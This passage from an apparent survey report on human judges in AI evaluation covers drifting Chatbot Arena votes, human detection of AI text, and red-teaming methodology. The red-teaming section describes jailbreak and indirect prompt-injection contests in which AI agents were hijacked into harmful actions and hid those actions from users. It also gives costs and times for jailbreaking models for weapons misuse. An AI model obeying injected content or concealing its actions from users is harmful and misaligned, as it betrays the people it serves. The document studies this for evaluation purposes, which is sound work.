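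The increase in "both are bad" votes came almost entirely at the expense of votes for a winner, while the share of ties barely changed. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they favoured the stronger model about as often in August as in January. Its share of these votes averaged 66.5 per cent, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. A change of up to 1.9 points in either direction between January and mid-August is within the margin of error, but the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period.

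The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level in the first months, and from December on it stayed 4 to 6 points below. The fall may not mean much, because there were few votes in those months and they covered a small set of early models. Still, the evidence that relative verdicts held steady comes mainly from 2024.

A vote of "both are bad" is an absolute verdict, because the voter compares the answers with their own standard, whereas choosing the better answer only requires comparing the two with each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the drift with the psychologist Harry Helson's 1964 adaptation-level theory, according to which people judge things against a reference point formed from everything similar they have experienced. A voter who has used better chatbots will think less of both answers, but will usually still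 prefer the same one.

The threshold formula does not guarantee that the stronger model's share of decisive votes stays stable, as it did among these voters in 2024. A higher threshold removes some comparisons from the decisive votes. If the stronger model had usually won those comparisons, its share of the remaining decisive votes would have fallen.

Relative verdicts also stayed stable in a small replication, *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024). It repeated part of a 2020 evaluation, from before ChatGPT existed, in which judges ranked three explanations of a fact-check, two of them written by models. New judges ranked the explanations for 40 items by how much of the important information they covered, and the results followed a similar pattern to the original ones.

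Relative verdicts can still change when the task changes. In May 2025 Chatbot Arena launched an interface that lets voters continue a conversation after voting. Two newly drawn models take over, and both receive the winning reply as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that counting these follow-up votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The influence of style on votes stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025, so the new task is a more likely cause than a change in taste.

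### Prompts, servers, interface and voter turnover

Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated their analysis on many subsets of the votes to check the other explanations. The table shows the main results, with 95 per cent margins of error calculated from their standard errors.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | ±0.35 |
| Easy English prompts, one question only | 1.30 | ±0.33 |
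| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 | ±0.39 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | ±0.31 |
| Between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 | ±0.94 |
| Between all changes to the voting page | 1.03 | ±0.61 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 | ±0.25 |
| Same voter, same pair | 2.30 | ±1.33 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | ±0.25 |

The most obvious alternative explanation is that prompts became harder, since people may test chatbots more severely as they learn what the models can do. The records include each prompt's language and whether it involved code or mathematics, and a language model had labelled every prompt for seven kinds of difficulty. Adjusting for all of these lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points, and the rise appeared in each of the seven most common languages.

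However, the labels may miss differences in difficulty. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculate that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend, assuming that even a complete description of the prompts would explain very little of how people vote. If a complete description could explain 10 per cent of the variation in votes, the unrecorded features would need to matter only 2.7 times as much as the recorded ones. The most direct check used prompts that many people had submitted and found a rise of 1.61 points a month, but it had too few votes to rule out no rise at all.

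A website can also run an unchanged model with new instructions or a different limit on answer length. Such changes often affect how much a model writes, so the researchers checked 40 models and found eight whose answers stayed about the same length. Verdicts on pairs of these eight models also became harsher. Harshness increased less than average, but these pairs cover different models and months, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of these changes to the setup.

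Changes to the voting page do not appear to explain the harsher verdicts. Developers altered the page's code 56 times during the period, but the share of "both are bad" votes rose between changes, and the jumps at the eleven largest changes were no bigger on average than those at arbitrarily chosen dates. The share jumped in the last week of the data, when traffic to the site surged. Without that week, the overall rise is 1.56 points a month.

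The last possible explanation, a change in who judges, cannot fully explain the harsher verdicts. If enthusiasts voted in 2023 and sceptics in 2024, the average verdict would become harsher without anyone changing their mind, which is called a composition effect. But 24,508 voters had records covering at least a month, and verdicts from these same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month.

Newcomers also became harsher. With each passing month, a newcomer's first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Later arrivals may have raised their standards by using chatbots elsewhere, or they may have been more demanding to begin with.

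### What remains uncertain about the voters

The records identify voters by network address, so "the same voter" could be several people in one office or household, and a regular voter who changes network looks like a newcomer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena attracts people interested in comparing AI systems. The general public's standards may have changed more or less than these voters' did.

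The data contain no text from the prompts or answers, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical material. They also could not tell whether voters had raised their threshold or were looking more closely. The stronger model's share of decisive votes did not rise, as it should have if voters had become much better at spotting differences in quality. But its share would also have stayed the same if voters had found extra faults equally in both answers.

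Better models are a plausible cause of the higher standards, but the average strength of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. Voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which suggests that any effect of experience builds up slowly. Among votes cast in the same month, those from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". Experience may have made these voters harsher, or demanding people may be more likely to keep voting.

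Another possible cause is that bad answers became rarer. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, reviews research showing that people usually become less willing to report something they seldom see. Some experiments have found the opposite, and the direction can depend on whether people learn after each verdict that they were right. Voters on Chatbot Arena get no such feedback. They may have begun to count milder faults as bad once serious ones became uncommon, but nobody has tested this on the site.

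The data end in August 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. A rise of 1.71 points a month is about 21 points a year, and a share of votes cannot grow at that rate for long. Standards may have levelled off or kept rising more slowly.

### Using frozen pairs to correct for drift

If voters become harsher towards all models at once, an evaluator can measure the change on some models and subtract it from the results of others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on a frozen model's pairs rises from 15 per cent in January to 22 per cent in June, while the share on frozen pairs without that model rises by 6 points. Subtracting the 6 points leaves a rise of 1 point specific to the model.

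Chen, Zheng and Zhu applied this correction to 18 frozen models with plenty of votes. Before the correction, 17 models showed a significant rise, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Anyone tracking each model separately would have concluded that those 17 had deteriorated. After they subtracted the monthly changes estimated from other models' pairs, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a downward trend.

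The correction's success is good evidence that the change was common to the models, so separate problems with each company's servers are an unlikely cause. It is weaker evidence that the voters caused the change, because harder prompts would also affect many pairs at once, and the correction would remove that effect too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest a stricter method of showing voters the same saved prompts and answers in every period.

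This differs from the anchoring that LMArena uses to compare ratings over time. LMArena fixes the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and expresses every other score relative to it. This keeps the ranking's scale constant, but it does not measure whether voters have become less satisfied with all the models.

Whether to remove the drift depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator needs a constant standard to check whether a product has deteriorated, but today's standard to find out whether customers are satisfied now. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting both. Developers face the same choice when they train models on labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", because an answer that passed in 2023 might have failed a year later.

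### Growth in chatbot use

The public has had more contact with AI text, though people who expect more from chatbots are not necessarily better at recognising it. Pew surveys found that 49 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot by early 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) breaks down the share who have ever used ChatGPT by age group.

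| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, so the last increase is less certain than the earlier ones. Adults under 30 were about eight times as likely as those aged 65 and over to have used ChatGPT in 2023, but about three times as likely in 2026. Age is therefore a worse substitute than it used to be for asking people directly about their chatbot use.

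These changes could affect the results of repeated tests. In the earlier example, a program fools 60 per cent of newcomers and 20 per cent of regular users. If everyone who had ever used ChatGPT counted as a regular user, a representative sample of American adults would have taken the program for a human 53 per cent of the time in 2023 and 42 per cent in 2026. The real change would probably be smaller, because this calculation counts people who tried ChatGPT only once as regular users, and because surveys of chatbot use have been poor predictors of skill in Turing tests.

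### Whether people are getting better at detection

No study appears to have given people the same text-detection task over several years. Researchers would need to show the same human and AI texts to a new, similar sample of people each year, so that any change in accuracy would come from the readers. But the results would show only how well people recognise the models that wrote those texts, and the signs readers use to recognise them often fail on newer models.

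Without such a study, researchers have to compare results from different experiments. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Seventeen concluded that people could not reliably do better than chance, and six that they could. Ramos suggests that accuracy has not improved meaningfully over time, or at least has not kept pace with AI.

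Ramos's review is weak evidence for a trend because it includes no studies from before 2025. Ramos also underrates some skilled judges by calculating margins of error from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physiotherapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy. With only two judges, Ramos's method gives a range from about 33 to 100 per cent, so Ramos does not count this result as clearly above chance.

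AI-generated content has also become harder to distinguish from real content since January 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People whose accuracy stayed the same over that period must therefore have become more skilled, and even those whose accuracy fell may have improved, but by less than the models did.

Wang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people who see human and AI writing mixed together online may come to find AI text more human-like, which could make it harder to detect. Visitors to Loth and colleagues' news website, however, became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 judgements. Nearly all the fragments were machine-written, so the visitors may only have learned to answer "machine" more often.

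The closest thing to a long record covers images and video. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, followed r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members discuss whether images and videos are real. In some posts, the poster already knows the answer, and a program reveals it after 12 hours with a summary of members' opinions. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the members' collective verdict was right on 72.3 per cent of the 285 posts that Elmas could check.

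The members caught 80 per cent of the AI items and wrongly flagged 33 per cent of the real ones. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 1.3 and a criterion slightly biased towards "AI". Over the year, the odds of wrongly flagging a real item rose by about 16 per cent a month. The odds of catching an AI item rose by about 14 per cent a month, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, despite a remark in the paper's introduction that it declined.

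The increases were similar on real and AI items, as they would be if the members' criterion had shifted. The members seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. But they judged different images each month, and the tools that make AI images improved during the year. If they had judged the same images throughout, the results might have shown that they also became more skilled.

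### AI vocabulary in human writing and speech

The human texts in detection tests are changing too. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) counted words typical of AI writing in articles from the academic publisher MDPI. The word "underscores" appeared in 0.8 per cent of articles in 2021 and 22.8 per cent in 2025. Much of this increase could come from authors who used a chatbot to write or edit their articles, so it does not show that people now write differently without one.

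*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2024) describes a test in which the judges stayed the same while the human texts changed. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, judged peer reviews of research papers from 2021 to 2024. They caught about the same share of AI-generated reviews every year, but flagged a growing share of the supposedly human ones. The researchers think this is because reviewers were increasingly using language models. Changes to the review form may also have contributed. The form had one section in 2021 and four by 2023, while the AI-generated reviews always had five, so human reviews came to look more like them.

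Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing of what people have absorbed, because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, with data that now extend to April 2026. They used software to select conversations that sounded spontaneous. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the usage trends of other words that had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release.

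In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared 44 per cent more often than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. The effect was weaker in education and business podcasts and absent in sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by clearly more than chance would explain.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also reports a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but no significant increase for "delve". The paper does not estimate how usage would have changed without chatbots, and it notes that some of these words may already have been growing more popular.

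An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that a chatbot can influence people's choice of words, at least briefly. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment lasted one session, so it does not show how long the habit persists.

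People can also drop a word once they associate it with AI. Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the general sample of podcasts, it ended 35 per cent below the level expected without ChatGPT. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have remained more common in human speech. Newer OpenAI models also use "delve" much less, so a reader who still looks for it will miss most of these models' writing.

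How well a sign identifies AI writing depends on how often both people and AI models use it. Suppose a word appears in 30 per cent of AI texts and 2 per cent of human texts, and a reader sees equal numbers of each. A text containing the word then has a 94 per cent chance of being AI-written. If people pick up the word until it appears in 10 per cent of their texts, the chance falls to 75 per cent. If newer models also reduce their use of it to 10 per cent of texts, the chance falls to 50 per cent, and a reader who still relies on the word will mislabel one human text for every AI text they correctly identify.

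## Red teaming: the tester's skill as part of the result

A red-teaming result depends on expertise in two ways. A tester has to make the system do something it shouldn't, and then someone has to decide whether what it did counts as a failure. Unskilled testers make a system look safer than it is, while a bad decision about what counts can make it look either safer or more dangerous. Suppose a tester who knows no chemistry gets a chatbot to write a recipe for a poison. Counting the recipe as a failure overstates the danger if it wouldn't work, and a reviewer who mistakes a working recipe for nonsense understates it.

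### How unevenly testers succeed

In an early large study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowdworkers try to make an AI assistant say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models now long out of date. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and a separate model scored how harmful the assistant's replies were.

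About 50 of the workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts, though this doesn't show how often they succeeded. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so they had a reason to hurry, and some reused one request with a few words changed. To measure skill separately, Ganguli and colleagues estimated how harmful a reply each worker tended to obtain, and found that some workers were particularly effective. Allowing for these differences didn't change how the models compared, probably because the researchers had assigned workers to models at random.

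The workers as a group also missed kinds of successful attack that the researchers found when they informally tested the models themselves. No worker tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. Many attempts by one kind of tester therefore don't cover what another kind would have tried.

Public competitions with cash prizes now attract more specialised testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one run by the company Gray Swan, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on the same platform, in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents (models that carry out tasks such as sorting email) through the material the agents were reading. They succeeded in 8,648 of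 271,588 attempts, or 3.2 per cent.

The top 50 participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the successes and about 88 per cent of the attempts. If the same people led both counts, they averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the others averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes. Both groups would then have succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time. If the 50 most successful participants were not exactly the 50 who tried most often, their success rate may have been somewhat higher. They may also have chosen harder targets, which would hide some of their skill. Still, much of the concentration of success in this contest came from some participants making far more attempts than others.

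Original discoveries are better evidence of unequal skill. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. In four of them, one person contributed every attack. The most widely effective group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. If its discoverer had not entered, the models might have looked safer, unless somebody else had found the same weakness.

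### Whether experience predicts success

The evidence on experience is thinner. Some of it comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which people solve computer-security puzzles. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) examined one where participants worked with AI assistants. The best scores generally went to those who rated their own expertise in AI and in such puzzles highly. But eight of the top ten had attended no more than two earlier contests, and four of them had attended none, so counting past contests would have been a poor way to pick the strongest team. The participants were using AI rather than attacking it, so the result may not carry over to red teaming.

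*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on defences developed at Anthropic, reports that applicants for a red-teaming programme classed themselves as newcomers, part-time testers or hobbyists, or full-time bug hunters. Most of those Anthropic invited had experience of attacking language models. Readers can therefore tell roughly which attackers the result covers. Researchers would have to compare success rates across the three groups to find out whether the labels predict success.

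The choice of tester probably matters most when the system is well defended. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98 per cent of them solved the introductory task, so it couldn't be used to tell good testers from poor ones, and a team of beginners would have been enough to expose that weakness. Only about 34 per cent solved the last task, though some of the rest may have run out of time or interest, so the drop doesn't measure skill alone.

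Dziemian and colleagues tried a selection of successful attacks on every model in the contest. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. The 276 that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, almost never worked on Opus. A team that could produce only attacks of the second kind would have reported almost no flaws in Opus.

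### What "no failure found" rules out

A few skilled people can determine whether a team finds anything. If the testers work independently and have chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of making the system fail, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose a weaker tester has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure in the time allowed, and a stronger tester has a 20 per cent chance. The table gives each team's chance of finding at least one failure.

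| Team | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 weaker testers | 10% |
| 95 weaker and 5 stronger testers | 70% |
| 5 stronger testers alone | 67% |
| 1,200 weaker testers | 70% |

For the team of 95 and 5, the calculation is 1 − 0.999⁹⁵ × 0.8⁵, or 1 − 0.91 × 0.33. Replacing five of the hundred testers raises the chance of finding a failure from 10 to 70 per cent, and the other 95 contribute only 3 of those 70 percentage points. A report that gives only the number of testers would not distinguish the two teams.

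The stronger testers must also have different ideas. If all five rely on the same method and so succeed or fail together, they are no more effective than one person, and the team's chance drops from 70 to 27 per cent. Recruiting five specialists from one laboratory may add less than the formula suggests.

If 100 similar testers work independently and none of them breaks the system, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that a tester of that kind has less than a 3 per cent chance of success. That limit does not apply to more skilled people. In the example, 100 weaker testers would have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, yet ten attackers as good as the stronger testers would have an 89 per cent chance of breaking the same system.

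Suppose five of the 100 testers are specialists, and they also find nothing. Their failure shows only that a specialist's chance of success is below 45 per cent, with the same confidence as before. The failures of the 95 weaker testers do not lower that limit. To lower it to 3 per cent, evaluators would need about 100 specialists, all of whom failed.

Counting attempts instead of people doesn't solve this problem. When a tester has run out of ideas, their next fifty attempts are not independent tests, and treating them as independent makes the limit look much tighter than it is.

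### Expert hours

Because skilled testers so often succeed eventually, some evaluators report how long the testers took. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it is supposed to refuse. The Institute had found one in every system it had tested. It also compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about the misuse of biology. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one system and more than 7 hours in the other.

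This is more informative than saying that both systems failed, and it specifies the kind of tester involved. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. But nobody can convert expert hours into novice hours without testing novices, and some novices might never succeed.

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the increase "a roughly 40-fold improvement". This treats the time as a property of the model, but it also depends on what was publicly known when the experts started. On the weaker system, the expert exploited a weakness that somebody else had already found and published, so the 10 minutes don't include the time spent discovering it. On the stronger system, the expert had to invent a new attack. If someone published that attack and nobody fixed the weakness,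 the next tester might also need only minutes, even though the model hadn't changed.

Luck also affects how long a search takes. If an expert had the same chance of success in every minute, however long the search had already lasted, single searches of 10 minutes and 7 hours would be compatible with average times that differ by a factor of anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. Real searches are probably less random than that, and the need for a new attack is separate evidence that the second system was harder to break. The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than the 40-fold estimate. Having several experts work separately on each system would give a better estimate and show how much the experts differ.

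The time also depends on what the expert is trying to obtain. Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological requests, but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Davies points out that such a model can look very robust in its system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) and then produce obviously toxic text for users soon after release.

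A team's total hours are also hard to interpret. The full title of *Constitutional Classifiers* refers to "thousands of hours" of red teaming, and the testers ranged from newcomers to full-time bug hunters. A thousand hours by newcomers would support a much weaker claim than a thousand by specialists. Even among equally skilled testers, one person working for ten hours can follow up early discoveries in a way that ten people working for one hour each cannot.

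### When the experts improve

An expert can search more in an hour in 2026 than in 2024, because testers learn from published attacks and from one another, and their tools improve. If experts became twice as fast during the six months between the Institute's two systems, the stronger system's 7 hours would equal 14 hours at the earlier speed, and its safeguards would be 84 times as hard to break as the weaker system's, rather than 42 times. A later model that also took 7 hours to break would be an improvement too, because it would have withstood faster attackers for the same length of time.

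Tools could change the unit more abruptly than training does. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated red teamer found more successful attacks than human testers had on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

Repeated competitions have the same problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, that competition ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, so regular participants have had many chances to practise. A new model with the same attack success rate as an older one had in the first round may well be safer, because its attackers knew more. But Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and the latest models for every round, and either could also change the rate.

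Evaluators could separate the causes by including a frozen model and some of the old scenarios in each round, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu did with frozen models to detect harsher voting on Chatbot Arena. If experts now break the old model in 5 minutes instead of 10, they have become twice as fast on it. The testers would need to use attacks that were not already public, because otherwise the comparison would measure only how well they knew the published ones.

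Red teams can also state their results as a cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. A dollar figure is easier to compare with an attacker's budget, but it still depends on the testers' skill. The $14,000 estimate reflects what FAR.AI's methods could achieve, and a better attacker might need less.

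### Who decides that an attack succeeded

People often disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read 1,000 of the crowdworkers' conversations and rate the attacks' success on the same five-point scale the workers had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker, measured by kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker.

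Some judgements need domain expertise that the workers may not have had. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of instructions for building a bomb, which nobody can assess properly without knowing about weapons. The estimates of the workers' skill also depended on lay judgement, because the model that scored replies for harm had learned from the workers' own choices. After each message, workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. A worker who obtained a subtle but dangerous answer that most others would have missed may have got little credit for it.

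Researchers now often let software decide whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many relied on a definition from earlier work or on the standard built into an automatic evaluator.

To find out how much this matters, Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic evaluators from these papers to the same replies. The replies came from two small, older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under two automated attacks. One evaluator looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, and four were prompts for GPT-4o. For one of the attacks, the first author also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand, using written guidelines. The table gives the success rates for that attack based on the first author's labels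 and on the two evaluators whose results for the models differed most.

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

One classifier counted about 10 successful attacks and the other about 40 in the same 520 replies from Llama 3. Llama 3 would have seemed the safer model to a team using HarmBench and the less safe one to a team using OpenAI Moderation. Only the difference found with OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The human labels and the other six evaluators showed little difference between the models.

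Part of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, for example, so it missed many replies containing fake news. But it also flagged replies in which Llama 3 had refused to help with a bomb, apparently because they mentioned bombs. That is an error under any definition of harm. Flagged refusals accounted for much of Llama 3's apparent weakness under this evaluator.

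The eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. The remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had counted as successes, so the evaluators disagreed mainly on the cases that determine the success rate. All eight found the other attack far more effective, though their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Changing the evaluator therefore preserved large differences between attacks but not small differences between models.

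The cut-off for counting a success can matter as much as the choice of evaluator. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5 under one set of instructions, counting ratings of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent. In signal detection terms, the criterion changed while the judge's sensitivity stayed the same.

The human labels in this study are one person's judgement, and Wan and colleagues don't treat them as the truth. They observe that an annotator who knows how to program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

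Expertise matters less when the failure is a specific action. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted, such as approving a request. A language model then usually judged whether the agent's final message hid this from the user, and an attack had to pass both checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts but met the other criteria in only about half of those, so the published rate was 8.5 per cent. The published rate therefore depended on the scoring criteria as well as on the testers and the model's behaviour.

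The number of attempts also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in that contest could try an attack privately before submitting it for judgement. Successes made up 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. A tester who experiments a hundred times before submitting one success lowers the success rate per attempt and raises the rate per submission.

### Lived experience as expertise

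For some harms, the people affected have the most relevant knowledge. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as less able than graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. After some training, the participants had 45 minutes to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice, and then judged the results themselves.

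They made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. The success rate was 63 per cent, or 80 per cent if the ambiguous cases are counted as successes. Several participants based their attempts on their own experiences. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and built a scenario around such a parent.

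Their experience also affected what they counted as harm. Some replies described discrimination as a fact of life and advised the graduate to overcome it by personal effort. Participants consistently judged these replies harmful because they presented injustice as something victims had to accept. An outsider might have read the advice as encouragement. Participants found it harder to judge replies that cited statistics, and some marked these as safe even though they had found them upsetting.

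Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, so they can't show that insiders find or recognise more harm. They cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. That could mean that insiders notice things others miss (higher sensitivity) or that they need less evidence before calling something harmful (a lower criterion). Subtle stereotypes have no answer key that could settle which explanation is right.

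Participants who were more sensitive to bias reported more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49. They may have been better attackers, but they also judged their own attempts, and someone who notices bias more readily would record more successes even if the chatbot replied to everyone in the same way. The optional templates may also have helped participants as much as their own experience did.

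The testers' distress rose sharply during the task, their regard for their own group fell, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. The team had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, to protect them. This was sensible, but it may have removed some of the people who would have judged the replies most severely.

A later study could separate eliciting harm from recognising it. It would give outsiders the same training, templates and time as insiders, then have both groups judge all the conversations without knowing who had produced them. If both groups saw more harm in the insiders' conversations, the insiders' experience would have made them better at eliciting it. If insiders saw more harm than outsiders did in every conversation, whichever group had produced it, their experience would have changed how they judged.

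## Measuring judges' expertise and adjusting scores for it

Evaluators need to know how expert the judges were before they can adjust a score for expertise. They can ask judges about their experience, give them a quiz, record how confident they feel, or test them on items with known answers. These methods often give different results, and choosing a poor one can push an adjustment in the wrong direction.

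### Self-reports and quizzes

Questionnaires are easy to use, but people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI seem to have little to do with how much they know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared such ratings with test scores. The average correlation was 0.055 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16), so there may be no relationship at all. All three studies came from one research programme and tested German speakers, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Self-rated knowledge did predict accuracy in Jones and Bergen's large public Turing test of 2023.

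Self-ratings may also reflect modesty. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, found that people with training in AI rated their literacy higher than people without it, but the difference was smaller among women. A questionnaire can't show whether the women had learned less or had learned as much and claimed less.

Researchers can ask judges how often they use chatbots instead of asking them to rate their own expertise, but frequent users are not always well informed. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave 401 online workers a 17-question quiz about AI and asked how often they had used five kinds of AI tool, such as writing assistants and image generators, in the previous six months. Workers with lower scores reported more use. Careless respondents may explain some of this, since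 a person who clicks at random will fail the quiz and may also overstate their use. But a researcher who treats frequent use as a sign of knowledge could rank less knowledgeable judges above more knowledgeable ones.

Quizzes measure knowledge directly. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) developed a 20-question multiple-choice test on generative AI and gave it to 83 students, who then worked on tasks with a chatbot. The test predicted how well the students did, but their own ratings of their skill with ChatGPT did not. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also found that self-reports did not predict students' performance on a science task with a language model.

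However, a student who works well with a chatbot may still be unable to recognise its prose. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents a longer test with 51 questions in six areas, including detecting AI. Its short version is more practical for an evaluation, but its 12 questions are too few to give a reliable separate score for detection.

### Stated confidence

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways confidence ratings can be informative. Judges are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. They have high metacognitive sensitivity if they are more confident when right than when wrong. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't help identify which verdicts to trust.

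The earlier studies of readers gave little reason to rely on confidence, since inexperienced readers were often sure of wrong answers. Milička and colleagues point out that most people have never had their ability to recognise AI text tested, so they have little basis for judging it. Evidence from images is more favourable. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.38 between confidence and accuracy among 1,667 people who judged portraits. If both follow a bell curve, the more confident of two people would be the more accurate one about 63 per cent of the time, which is not reliable enough for choosing individual judges.

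### Screening with known answers

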